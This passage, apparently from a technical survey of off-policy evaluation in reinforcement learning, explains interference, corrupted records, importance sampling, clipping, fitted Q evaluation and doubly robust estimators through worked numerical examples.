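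Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a changed environment from poor coverage of an unchanged one, since either can make the data after deployment differ from the log. More varied logging would help with poor coverage, but it couldn't reveal the effects of a change that hasn't happened yet. They also found that no single learning method did best under every kind of change, so a policy that performs well with new monitors may still perform badly with sicker patients.

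### When one person's treatment affects another

All the calculations so far assume that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. Without some such restriction, the outcome could depend on everyone's treatment in every period. *Natural Disasters and the Nonprofit Sector* (2026) counts 2^(NT) potential outcomes for each person in any one period when there are N people, T periods and two treatments. With ten people and two periods, that is more than a million.

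For example, a programme might coach people for job interviews in a town with 100 jobseekers and 50 vacancies. The log comes from a period when a lottery gave coaching to ten people. Nine of them found jobs, and the other 90 jobseekers filled the remaining 41 vacancies, a success rate of 46%. Importance sampling would estimate the value of coaching everyone at 0.90, but the true value is 0.50 because coaching creates no vacancies.

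The lottery makes the two groups comparable but doesn't solve this problem. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces the point to a 2006 paper by Sobel, who showed that simply comparing treated and untreated people mixes direct effects with spillovers, even under random assignment. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If bed nets also protect neighbouring households that didn't receive them, those households do better than they otherwise would have, and the nets look less useful than they are. Zhang and Imai (2023) warn that ignoring interference can bias the evaluation of learned policies and make the policies ineffective.

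One remedy is to assume that people affect only others in their own group, such as a household or village. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) applies this assumption to cash transfers in Bogotá, which families received on condition that the child attended school at least 80% of the time. A transfer for one child can affect siblings who receive none, partly because they compete for the household's education money. The researchers compared policies that had to reach a target outcome and kept each household's children together when splitting the data for training and testing.

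Allowing for these spillovers and tailoring the treatment probabilities to each child saved substantial resources at lower targets. The savings disappeared at targets of 0.79 to 0.80 because a policy could only reach those targets by treating most children. The comparison shows how much the assumption about siblings matters to the choice of policy, but it relied on estimated outcomes for held-out households, and nobody observed the selected policies in use.

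Overlap is harder to satisfy when the unit is a whole household. If the logging policy treats each child independently with probability 0.2, all four children in a household receive a transfer only 0.16% of the time. Evaluators often reduce the problem by assuming that other people's treatments matter only through a summary, such as the share of neighbours treated. Ananth (2026), in *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations*, uses such summaries to apply results from a pilot population to a different one. *Partial Identification of Policy Values under Network Interference* gives distant neighbours less influence and computes a range for the policy's value where the log lacks overlap.

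Random assignment can itself create a spillover. In experiments with cash and in-kind transfers, *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* finds negligible average effects on the consumption and assets of households that received nothing. But when a lottery within the village decided who got the transfer, the excluded households suffered psychologically in the longer term. This harm was concentrated among the poorest and didn't appear when recipients qualified under eligibility rules. If well-being is the outcome, a log from such a lottery could exaggerate the benefit of a policy that selects by eligibility, because the untreated households in the log are worse off than they would be under that policy.

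### Missing and corrupted records

The formula for the candidate's value assumes that the log is a faithful sample of trajectories under the behaviour policy. Suppose a hospital gives "new" to 1,000 patients and "standard" to another 1,000, and 700 in each group recover. If 100 of the patients who did badly on "new" move to another hospital and drop out of the records, the recorded success rate for "new" becomes 700 out of 900, or 78%, which makes it look eight percentage points better than "standard" when the two are equally effective. An evaluator who knows that 100 records are missing, but not their outcomes, can only say that the true rate for "new" is between 70% and 80%.

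Complete records can still describe the actions wrongly. Rawat lists consistency among the requirements for a causal interpretation, which means that the observed outcome must be the outcome under the actions actually taken. If the log records "new" both for patients who finished the course and for those who stopped after a day, the estimate is for a mixture of two treatments. When software groups measurements into four-hour blocks, a blood pressure reading taken after a dose can also appear to be part of the situation in which the doctor chose the dose.

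Confidence bounds offer little protection against bad records, since they usually assume that every record is genuine. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines algorithms that are guaranteed, with high probability, to return a policy at least as good as the current one. (Algorithms with guarantees of this type are called "Seldonian".) It shows that even one corrupted record can cause some existing methods to badly violate their guarantee. It also presents a more robust algorithm, which requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) extends the study of deliberate corruption to off-policy evaluation more generally.

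Ozisik and Thomas analysed an attacker because a method that withstands deliberate corruption also withstands accidental errors. Such errors are common enough. A well-known application to sepsis used data from doctors' handwritten notes, and notes from a busy intensive care unit are hard for software to read. Deleting every strange record is unsafe because rare but real events can look like errors, and they may be the disasters that the evaluation most needs to include.

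### Which conditions can be checked

A developer who controls how the data are collected can secure some of the five conditions by randomising the logged actions.

| Condition | Can the log reveal a violation? | Does randomised logging secure it? | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Usually, if the action probabilities are known | Yes, for every action given a positive probability | How untried actions resemble familiar ones |
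| Sequential ignorability | Only occasionally | Yes, if the log includes everything the randomiser used | Which unrecorded causes influenced people's choices |
| Stationarity | Only for past changes | No | Whether the future will resemble the log |
| No interference | Sometimes, if the treated share varies between groups | No | Who can affect whom |
| Complete, correct records | Partly, through audits | No | What the missing or wrong records would have contained |

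A simple check for overlap is to average the importance weights, which should come to 1 in the long run if the condition holds. In the house-rule log they average 0.36, and the shortfall of 0.64 is exactly the share of the candidate's trajectories that the log cannot contain. The check is less useful over long horizons, where a low average may only mean that the log does not yet include a few very large weights. Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions in their simulations. When people made the logged decisions, nobody knows the exact probabilities, and an action that never appears may have been forbidden or merely rare.

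Violations of ignorability are sometimes detectable. For example, if a flu drug also seems to prevent broken legs, the patients who received it probably differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed. But finding no effect on broken legs is only weak evidence of ignorability, because a hidden cause may affect recovery from flu without affecting the risk of a broken leg.

The developer can detect interference by varying the share of people treated from one group to another. Suppose a second town also has 100 jobseekers and 50 vacancies, but coaches 50 of the jobseekers. If 45 of those find jobs, only five vacancies remain for the other 50 people, so the success rate without coaching is 10%, compared with 46% in the first town. The developer can detect this displacement by comparing uncoached people across the two towns, but not from either town's log alone.

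Randomisation ensures ignorability only for the actions that the software randomised. If the software recommends treatments at random and doctors override some of them for unrecorded reasons, the treatments that patients receive are confounded. The evaluator can still use the recommendations, which remain random, to estimate the value of recommending treatments to these doctors. That estimate will hold after deployment only if the doctors keep overriding the software in the same way.

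## Reweighting logged outcomes

Importance sampling multiplies each logged return by its importance weight and averages the results. Physicists used forerunners of the technique in the 1940s. Precup, Sutton and Singh brought it to off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). They knew of only one earlier method that handled whole sequences properly, a weighted average that Sutton and Barto had described briefly in 1998.

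### Why the environment cancels out

The candidate's value is the sum of all possible returns, each multiplied by its trajectory's probability under the candidate. Multiplying and dividing every term by the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy turns this sum into an average over the logs:

$$V(\pi_e)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big].$$

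Statisticians call this a change of measure. It requires overlap, since otherwise some terms would divide by zero. Writing out the two trajectory probabilities gives

$$w(\tau)=\frac{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The starting-state and transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight, so they cancel. A hospital can therefore evaluate a dosing rule without modelling how patients respond to the drug, if it knows how likely each policy was to choose each dose.

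The ordinary importance sampling estimator is the average of wG over the n logged trajectories. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible logs equals the candidate's true value, but the estimate from any single log can be far off.

### What reweighting costs in the two-decision example

The candidate picks "new" four times as often as the behaviour policy (0.8 against 0.2) and "standard" a quarter as often. A trajectory with two "new" actions therefore has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16. With one "new" action the weight is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and with none it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

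A log of 1,000 trajectories that matched the expected frequencies would contain 32 successes after two "new" actions, 240 after one and 448 after none. The estimate would be (32 × 16 + 240 × 1 + 448 × 0.0625) / 1,000 = 0.78, which is correct, but the 32 successes after two "new" actions contribute about two thirds of it. If the log contained 46 trajectories with two "new" actions instead of 40, with the same success rates, the estimate would rise to about 0.855.

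The variance of the weighted return measures this instability. Because G is either 0 or 1, the mean of (wG)² is

0.04 × 0.80 × 16² + 0.32 × 0.75 × 1² + 0.64 × 0.70 × 0.0625² ≈ 8.43,

and subtracting 0.78² leaves a variance of about 7.8. The return has a variance of only 0.17 when the candidate itself is running.

Suppose the team treats the baseline of 0.72 as known and uses a normal approximation for the 95% lower bound. If the estimate happens to equal the true value, the bound clears the baseline when

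$$0.78-1.645\sqrt{\frac{7.8}{n}}\ \ge\ 0.72,$$

which takes about 5,900 logged trajectories. About 130 would be enough if the team could run the candidate. Even with 5,900, the estimate falls below 0.78 in about half of all logs, and the candidate then fails. Passing in 80% of logs would take about 13,400.

*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) splits the variance into two parts. One comes from randomness in the outcomes after given actions, and the other from how often each action happens to appear in the log. In the example, the outcomes contribute about 1.7 and the mix of actions about 6.1. The evaluator can remove most of the larger part because the behaviour policy's probabilities give the expected mix.

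### Effective sample size and the horizon

The effective sample size is a rough measure of how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n if every weight is 1. In a large log, it is close to n divided by the mean squared weight. At each decision in the example, the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25. Both policies choose independently at each decision, so the mean squared weight over H decisions is 3.25^H.

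| Decisions | Mean squared weight | 1,000 trajectories divided by it | Trajectories needed to match 1,000 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 308 | 3,250 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 95 | 10,600 |
| 5 | 363 | 2.8 | 363,000 |
| 10 | 131,000 | 0.008 | 131 million |

This exponential growth, often called the curse of horizon, is faster the more the two policies differ. A candidate that picks "new" 30% of the time, against the behaviour policy's 20%, has a mean squared weight of 1.06 per decision and only 1.8 over ten decisions. Modest changes to an existing policy are therefore much easier to evaluate than radical ones.

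An effective sample size computed from the log can fail to show that the log has no examples of what the candidate would normally do. With ten decisions, 88% of the candidate's trajectories contain at least seven "new" actions, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the behaviour policy's do. About 42% of logs with 1,000 trajectories contain no trajectories with that many. In a typical log of that kind, the effective sample size is about ten, which seems poor but usable. The average weight is a clearer warning sign, since it would be about 0.12 instead of 1.

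### Weighting each reward separately

A reward at the third decision cannot depend on actions taken at the seventh. Precup and colleagues therefore weight each reward only by the actions up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_{i,t}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}.$$

They proved that this per-decision estimator is also unbiased. Whatever has happened by decision t, the product of the later ratios has an expected value of 1, so leaving it out doesn't change the expected estimate, but can remove a lot of noise. With ten decisions, the mean squared weight on the third reward is 3.25³, or about 34, instead of 131,000.

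The benefit of per-decision weighting depends on when the rewards arrive. The two-decision example has a single reward at the end, so it gives the same estimate as before. The same is true when a hospital records only whether the patient survived. Discounting reduces the influence of late rewards, but in this example the discount factor would have to be below about 0.55 to offset the growth of the weights.

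Per-decision weighting can increase the variance. Suppose the first decision always earns 1, and the second earns −1 for "new" and 0 for "standard". The return is then 0 if the second action is "new" and 1 if it is "standard". Ordinary weighting multiplies the largest weights by a return of 0, and its variance is 0.12. Per-decision weighting gives the two rewards different weights, so the 1 and −1 no longer cancel, and the variance is 8.4.

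Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found the same effect in small two-step problems. In one, the variance was 0.12 with ordinary weighting and 0.2448 with per-decision weighting. They traced the higher variance to the covariance between weighted rewards at different steps. They also gave conditions under which the per-decision estimator's variance grows only polynomially with the horizon while the ordinary estimator's grows exponentially, so per-decision weighting often does reduce variance over long horizons.

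### Self-normalisation and control variates

The log with 46 trajectories of two "new" actions has an average weight of 1.094. The evaluator knows that the average should be 1, so this log contains too many heavily weighted trajectories. The self-normalised estimator, which is also called weighted importance sampling, corrects for this by dividing by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

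Here it gives 0.855 / 1.094 ≈ 0.782, almost exactly the true value. In large logs, the variance per trajectory falls from 7.8 to 1.7, and the lower bound exceeds the baseline after about 1,280 trajectories instead of 5,900.

The estimate also stays within the range of the logged returns, while an ordinary importance sampling estimate can fall outside it. For example, in a log of 100 trajectories with five successes after two "new" actions and 24 successes after one, ordinary importance sampling would give the candidate a success rate of about 1.04.

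The self-normalised estimator is biased. With a single logged trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, so its expected value is 0.72, the value of the behaviour policy. The bias shrinks quickly as the log grows, to about −0.0002 at 1,000 trajectories, compared with a standard error of 0.041. It is a bigger concern over long horizons, where a few trajectories can hold nearly all the weight. The estimate then looks plausible but mostly reflects whichever trajectories happen to be in the log.

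Dividing by a random total also makes each term depend on all the others, which complicates confidence bounds. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) suggests that this dependence is one reason the self-normalised estimator has few finite-sample guarantees.

Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 states and two actions per state. The policy under evaluation took the first action 80% of the time. The behaviour policy took it half the time in one test and 20% of the time in a harder test, which had the same contrast as the two-decision example. With up to 1,000 trajectories, ordinary importance sampling was noisy and converged slowly, while the self-normalised version did much better. Per-decision weighting was fairly efficient in the long run in the easier test but slow in the harder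 one. Surprisingly, combining per-decision weights with self-normalisation worked fairly poorly in both tests.

Another way to use the known average weight is to subtract a correction instead of dividing:

$$\hat V_{\beta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_iG_i-\beta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i-1\right).$$

The term in brackets is an additive control variate, a quantity that has a known mean of zero and is correlated with the error in the estimate. The estimator remains unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Its variance is lowest when β = Cov(w, wG) / Var(w), which is 0.80 in the example. With this β, the log with too many heavy trajectories gives 0.855 − 0.80 × 0.094 ≈ 0.780.

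Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with the best β, this estimator's mean squared error is no higher than that of self-normalisation in large logs. In such logs, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the candidate's own value, which is usually not the best choice. The proof assumes bounded rewards and weights.

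The size of the gain varies widely. In the two-decision example, the candidate's value of 0.78 is close to the best β, so the variance falls by only about 0.2%. But suppose a website's old policy shows item A to 10% of visitors and item B to the rest, while the candidate shows each to half. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, the candidate's value is 0.5 but the best β is 1. The variance is 0.69 with self-normalisation and 0.25 with the control variate, so with the control variate the website would need only 36% as much data for the same precision.

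In practice the evaluator has to estimate β. Estimating β and the value from the same log introduces a bias of the same order as that of self-normalisation. Estimating them on separate parts of the data avoids this bias. Jeunen and Gupta recommend the control variate once a modest amount of data is available, but still regard self-normalisation as a stable, convenient default for very small logs.

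### When the behaviour probabilities are unknown

If doctors chose the logged treatments, the evaluator has to estimate the behaviour probabilities. This can give a better result than using the true probabilities. For example, the evaluator can replace the true probability of each action sequence with its share of the log. If 46 of 1,000 trajectories contain two "new" actions, when 40 were expected, the weight becomes 0.64 / 0.046 ≈ 13.9 instead of 16, which compensates exactly for the six extra trajectories. Li and colleagues show that this method is the same as averaging the returns after each action and combining the averages in the candidate's proportions. It removes the part of the variance that comes from the mix of actions, and in large logs no estimator can do better in the worst case.

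Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* why estimating the behaviour policy's action probabilities as if they depended on earlier actions can reduce the variance even when they don't. In the two-decision example, the behaviour policy picks "new" with probability 0.2 regardless of earlier actions. Estimating that one probability from the log reduces the variance from 7.8 to 5.0. Estimating it separately after each possible first action reduces the variance to 1.7, because the weights can then correct for chance imbalances between whole sequences of actions.

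| Method in the two-decision example | Variance per trajectory | Trajectories until the bound clears 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate | 0.17 | 130 |
| Ordinary, true probabilities | 7.8 | 5,900 |
| Ordinary, one estimated probability | 5.0 | 3,750 |
| Ordinary, probabilities estimated by history | 1.7 | 1,280 |
| Self-normalised | 1.7 | 1,280 |
| Additive control variate, best β | 1.7 | 1,280 |

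These figures are for large samples, and using estimated probabilities can give inaccurate results in small logs. A log of 50 trajectories has a 13% chance of containing none with two "new" actions. That sequence then contributes nothing to the estimate, so on average the estimate is about 0.07 too low. With ten decisions there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a log of ordinary size would lack most of those the candidate favours. Zhou and colleagues proved an upper bound on the bias that grows exponentially with the horizon. In their tests on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, using more history generally reduced the per-decision estimator's total error in large samples but increased its bias.

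A wrong model of the behaviour policy is more dangerous, because more data won't correct it. If the evaluator believes the probability of "new" is 0.18 when it is 0.20, the average weight per decision is 1.084 instead of 1. The average weight grows to about 1.18 over two decisions and 2.24 over ten, so a mistake of two percentage points would roughly double the estimate. Self-normalisation would remove the overall inflation but leave the relative weights wrong.

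*From Weighting to Modeling* (Zhu, 2026) avoids dividing by small probabilities. For problems with a single decision, the method multiplies each logged reward by the candidate policy's probability of the action, fits a smooth curve that predicts this product from the behaviour probability, and adds up the curve's predictions over all the actions. The curve can correct for distorted estimates of the behaviour probabilities, as long as different true probabilities still have different estimates. In the paper's experiments, the method had lower variance than ordinary weighting and kept the bias low. However, the paper's bound on the mean squared error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the usual rate for ordinary weighting, so the advantage may not last in very large logs.

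### Clipping the largest weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap M with M, which reduces variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 10 in the two-decision example, the weight after two "new" actions falls from 16 to 10. The per-trajectory variance drops from 7.8 to 3.1, and the expected estimate drops from 0.78 to 0.588. Clipping at this cap lowers the mean squared error only when the log has fewer than about 130 trajectories. In larger logs, the squared bias exceeds the reduction in the estimate's variance.

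*Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) shows that the bias from capping the weights depends on how much weight lies beyond the thresholds, and that this bias approaches zero as the sample grows if the thresholds widen with it. An evaluator can therefore raise the cap as the log grows.

Clipping tends to favour policies that resemble the logging policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives an example in which the logging policy chooses one action far more often than the others. Policies that usually choose other actions get weights above the cap, so clipping underestimates their rewards. A team that selects policies by clipped estimates may therefore choose one that barely differs from the policy it already has.

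Clipping can make the candidate look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the evaluator measures successes or failures, as with actions missing from the log. With the cap of 10, the estimated success rate is too low, at 58.8%. The estimated failure rate is also too low, at 17.2% instead of the true 22%, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The two estimates add up to only 76% because clipping has removed 24% of the total weight.

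Tangri and Calliess (2026) face this problem in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* because they estimate safety costs, which a deployed policy must keep below a limit. They clip per-decision weights and monitor the average clipped weight, which they call the retained mass. If it is below 1, the clip is reducing some weights, and the shortfall limits the size of the bias. In the two-decision example, the retained mass is 0.76, so the bias in a success or failure rate is at most 0.24.

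They also clip the whole product of ratios instead of each ratio separately. A high ratio at one decision often offsets a low ratio at another, and clipping each ratio first removes that offset. Suppose a ten-decision version of the example needs a maximum weight of 100,000. Clipping the product at 100,000 keeps 90% of the total weight, while clipping each ratio at 3.16, which gives the same maximum, keeps only 16%.

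Clipping helps most when a few very large weights dominate the log. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested caps of 5, 10 and 50 on datasets where the true values were known, and found that clipping did not fix importance weighting. The problem came from many moderately large weights, so there were no extreme weights for clipping to reduce.

### Step-wise weights in a music recommender

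In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) applied per-decision weights to a retrieval system, which picks promising tracks from a very large music catalogue. They used Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion user interactions. Each trajectory was a run of consecutive recommendations to one user. A track earned a reward of 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 depending on the share of the track the user played. The discount factor was 0.9.

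Nobody had recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict which track the old system would recommend. They clipped the weights at 10 for evaluation. They did not self-normalise the step-wise weights, because sessions differ in length and self-normalising would have weighted their steps unevenly.

The average logged return was 0.5855. The step-wise estimate for the policy trained by reinforcement learning was 1.4677, about two and a half times as high. Two policies trained by supervised learning scored 1.3065 and 1.3317. Estimates from a learned model of user feedback were 0.53 to 0.54 for all three policies.

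Matveev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to clipping and to errors in the estimated behaviour probabilities. The errors are a more likely explanation, since small errors compound over a session, while clipping can only have lowered the estimates because the rewards are never negative. The result for the policy that scored 1.3065 also suggests such errors. That policy was trained to predict the next track in the logs, so it should behave much like the old system, yet its estimated return was more than twice the logged one.

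The reinforcement-learning policy ranked first under every estimator, which is some evidence that it is the best of the three. The step-wise figures are far weaker evidence of how much it would improve on the old system. The researchers did not test any of the policies on live users.

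## Value models and doubly robust estimates

Reweighting needs logged trajectories that resemble the candidate's from start to finish, which are rare when there are many decisions. A value model instead predicts the future reward that follows each action in each state. The evaluator can then estimate the candidate's value by combining parts of different trajectories, such as one patient's first day and another's second. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, call this the direct method. It needs no weights or behaviour probabilities, but errors in the predictions carry over to the estimate.

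### A learned model of the environment

One version of the direct method estimates the environment itself. For every state and action, the evaluator uses the log to estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state. The evaluator then computes the candidate's average return in this estimated environment, by simulation or exact calculation.

In the two-decision example, the state can be the number of "new" actions so far. If the evaluator estimates a separate success rate after zero, one and two "new" actions, the variance is 1.7, the same as for the better reweighting methods.

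A stronger assumption can reduce the variance further. If each "new" action adds the same amount to the chance of success, the evaluator can fit a straight line to all the trajectories. The many trajectories with zero or one "new" action then help to estimate the chance of success after two. The variance falls to about 1.0, and the lower bound exceeds the baseline after about 740 trajectories.

But suppose that two "new" actions succeed only 65% of the time, as in the earlier example where the candidate is worth 0.684 and the current policy 0.714. With unlimited data, the fitted line predicts success rates of 0.706, 0.726 and 0.746 for zero, one and two "new" actions. Its error averages only 1.5 percentage points across the logged trajectories, but it is 9.6 points after two "new" actions, and the candidate takes two in 64% of its trajectories. The evaluator would estimate the candidate's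 value at 0.738, so the team would replace the current policy with a worse one.

Errors can also build up over time, because each predicted state is used to predict the next. If patients have a 99% chance of surviving each day and the model estimates 99.5%, it predicts that 78% will survive 50 days, when only 61% will.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Another version skips the environment and learns the values directly. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from state s onwards if the decision-maker takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

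$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].$$

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Fitted Q evaluation solves this equation with a series of regressions, working backwards:

1. At the last decision, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the state and action.
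2. In each state, average the predictions over the candidate's action probabilities. This gives the value of the state.
3. At the decision before, add each logged reward to the discounted value of the state that followed, and fit a regression that predicts this sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first decision, then average the values of the starting states.

In the original two-decision example, accurate regressions at the last decision predict 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80. If the first action was "standard", the candidate's second choice gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.74. If the first action was "new", it gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.79. The candidate's value is then 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.78.

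When there is no fixed last decision, the evaluator fits a single Q-function and repeats the update until the predictions converge. With a small table of states and actions, this gives the same answer as evaluating the policy in a model of the environment estimated from the same records. Larger problems need a regression that generalises across states, such as a linear function of features or a neural network. The result then depends on which functions the regression can represent.

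### Realizability and completeness

Realizability means that the candidate's true Q-function belongs to the class of functions that the regression can fit. Completeness is much stricter, because it requires that applying one exact Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Fitted Q evaluation builds its regression targets from its own earlier predictions, which start out wrong, so the class has to fit these intermediate targets as well as the true Q-function.

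*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without completeness. The example has six "upper" states, where the single feature equals 0.1, and one "lower" state, where it equals 1. The predicted value of a state is a coefficient β times its feature. The true β is 1, so realizability holds. But the lower state makes up only about 5% of the data, while the policy under evaluation spends 79% of its discounted time there.

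If β is too high, the estimated value of the lower state is too high, and so are the targets for upper states that lead to it. Because the feature is only 0.1 in the upper states, β has to rise a lot to match those targets. Each update multiplies the error in β by about 2.1, so ten updates turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 17, even with unlimited data.

Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. He suggests measuring Bellman residuals, the gaps between the two sides of the Bellman equation, on records held out from the fitting. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the class is probably too simple. Small residuals are weaker evidence for a model, because the held-out records come from the same log, and the straight line in the earlier example would look accurate on them too.

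### Why good features are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that, in general, no method can use realizability alone to estimate a policy's value accurately from a reasonable number of records. They assumed that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression is accurate for problems with a single decision. With H decisions, any method may still need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With eight features, that is about a million records for ten decisions and about a trillion for twenty.

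With eight features, the proof uses four ordinary states and one special state at each decision. The special state's features force its value to be twice what an ordinary state earns by taking the first of two available actions. That action leads to the next special state, so values double with each step back from the end and grow by a factor of 1,024 over ten decisions.

The log contains only ordinary states, where the only reward is a win or loss of 1 at the last decision. In one version of the environment, wins and losses are equally likely and the candidate's value is 0. In the other, the average final reward is 1/1,024, but the candidate's value is 1 because it starts in a special state. To tell the two versions apart, the evaluator must distinguish an average final reward of 1/1,024 from 0, which takes around a million observed final rewards. The least-squares version of fitted Q evaluation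 is unbiased in this problem, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does with trajectory weights.

Realizability can be insufficient even when a log has overlap, which this one arguably lacks because the special states never appear in it. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, for problems where the number of states can be arbitrarily large. They limit how much more often a policy may visit any state-action pair than the pair appears in the log. Their main result is about learning a policy, but the construction extends to evaluating one.

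Two further conditions make the problem manageable. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with completeness and good feature coverage, the data needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features. (Learning a policy is harder. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that completeness can be insufficient when the log is only sure to cover the best policy well.)

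The other condition is that the candidate policy stays close to the logged data. Wang and colleagues compare the features of the logged states and actions with those the candidate would produce one step later, which gives a mismatch factor for each decision. Their bound on the squared error multiplies these factors together. Over 50 decisions, a factor of 1.1 at each decision gives a product of 117, and a factor of 2 gives about 10¹⁵.

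### Prediction plus weighted residual

The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. In the simplest case, the evaluator predicts the same return c for every trajectory. The importance weights average 1, so for any c,

$$V(\pi_e)=c+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w\,(G-c)\big].$$

In the two-decision example, predicting 0.75 for every trajectory cuts the variance from about 7.8 to 1.7. The lower bound then exceeds the baseline after about 1,300 trajectories instead of 5,900. This constant prediction is the additive control variate from the previous section, with β fixed at 0.75.

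The prediction helps because the large weights multiply residuals, which are small on average, instead of returns. After two "new" actions, the average residual is 0.05, while the average return is 0.80, so a few extra trajectories of this kind change the estimate much less. The log with 46 of them instead of 40 gives an estimate of 0.784, compared with 0.855 from ordinary importance sampling. Perfect predictions would reduce the variance only from 1.72 to 1.70, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from chance in the outcomes.

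With a fitted Q-function, the evaluator can make a separate prediction at every step:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat v_1(s_{i,1})+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t}+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1})-\hat q_t(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

Here q̂ is the fitted Q-function, and v̂ is its average over the candidate's actions and is zero after the last decision. The weight wₜ is the product of the probability ratios up to decision t. The term in round brackets is the Bellman residual of one logged step.

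If the weights are correct but the predictions are wrong, the weighted logged actions occur as often as they would under the candidate policy, so on average each q̂ cancels the v̂ for the same decision. Only the weighted rewards remain, and they average to the candidate's value. If instead the predictions are correct, the Bellman equation makes every residual average zero, even when it is multiplied by a wrong weight. The estimate then equals, on average, the predicted value of the starting states, which is correct.

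### What "doubly robust" promises

The doubly robust estimate converges to the true value if either the predictions or the weights converge to their own true values. The table shows what each method converges to in the two-decision example, where the true value is 0.78. The wrong model predicts 0.75 for every trajectory. The wrong weights are calculated as if the behaviour policy picked "new" 18% of the time instead of the true 20%.

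| Model | Weights | Model alone | Ordinary reweighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.780 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.750 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

The last row has no guarantee. The bias comes from the product of the weight error and the prediction error, so it is small if both errors are modest. Over long horizons, the weight error may be large. With ten decisions, the same mistake about the behaviour policy raises the average weight to 2.24. If the model's predictions are 0.03 too low for every sequence of actions, the correction adds about 0.067 instead of 0.03. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.037 too high, a larger error than the model's 0.03.

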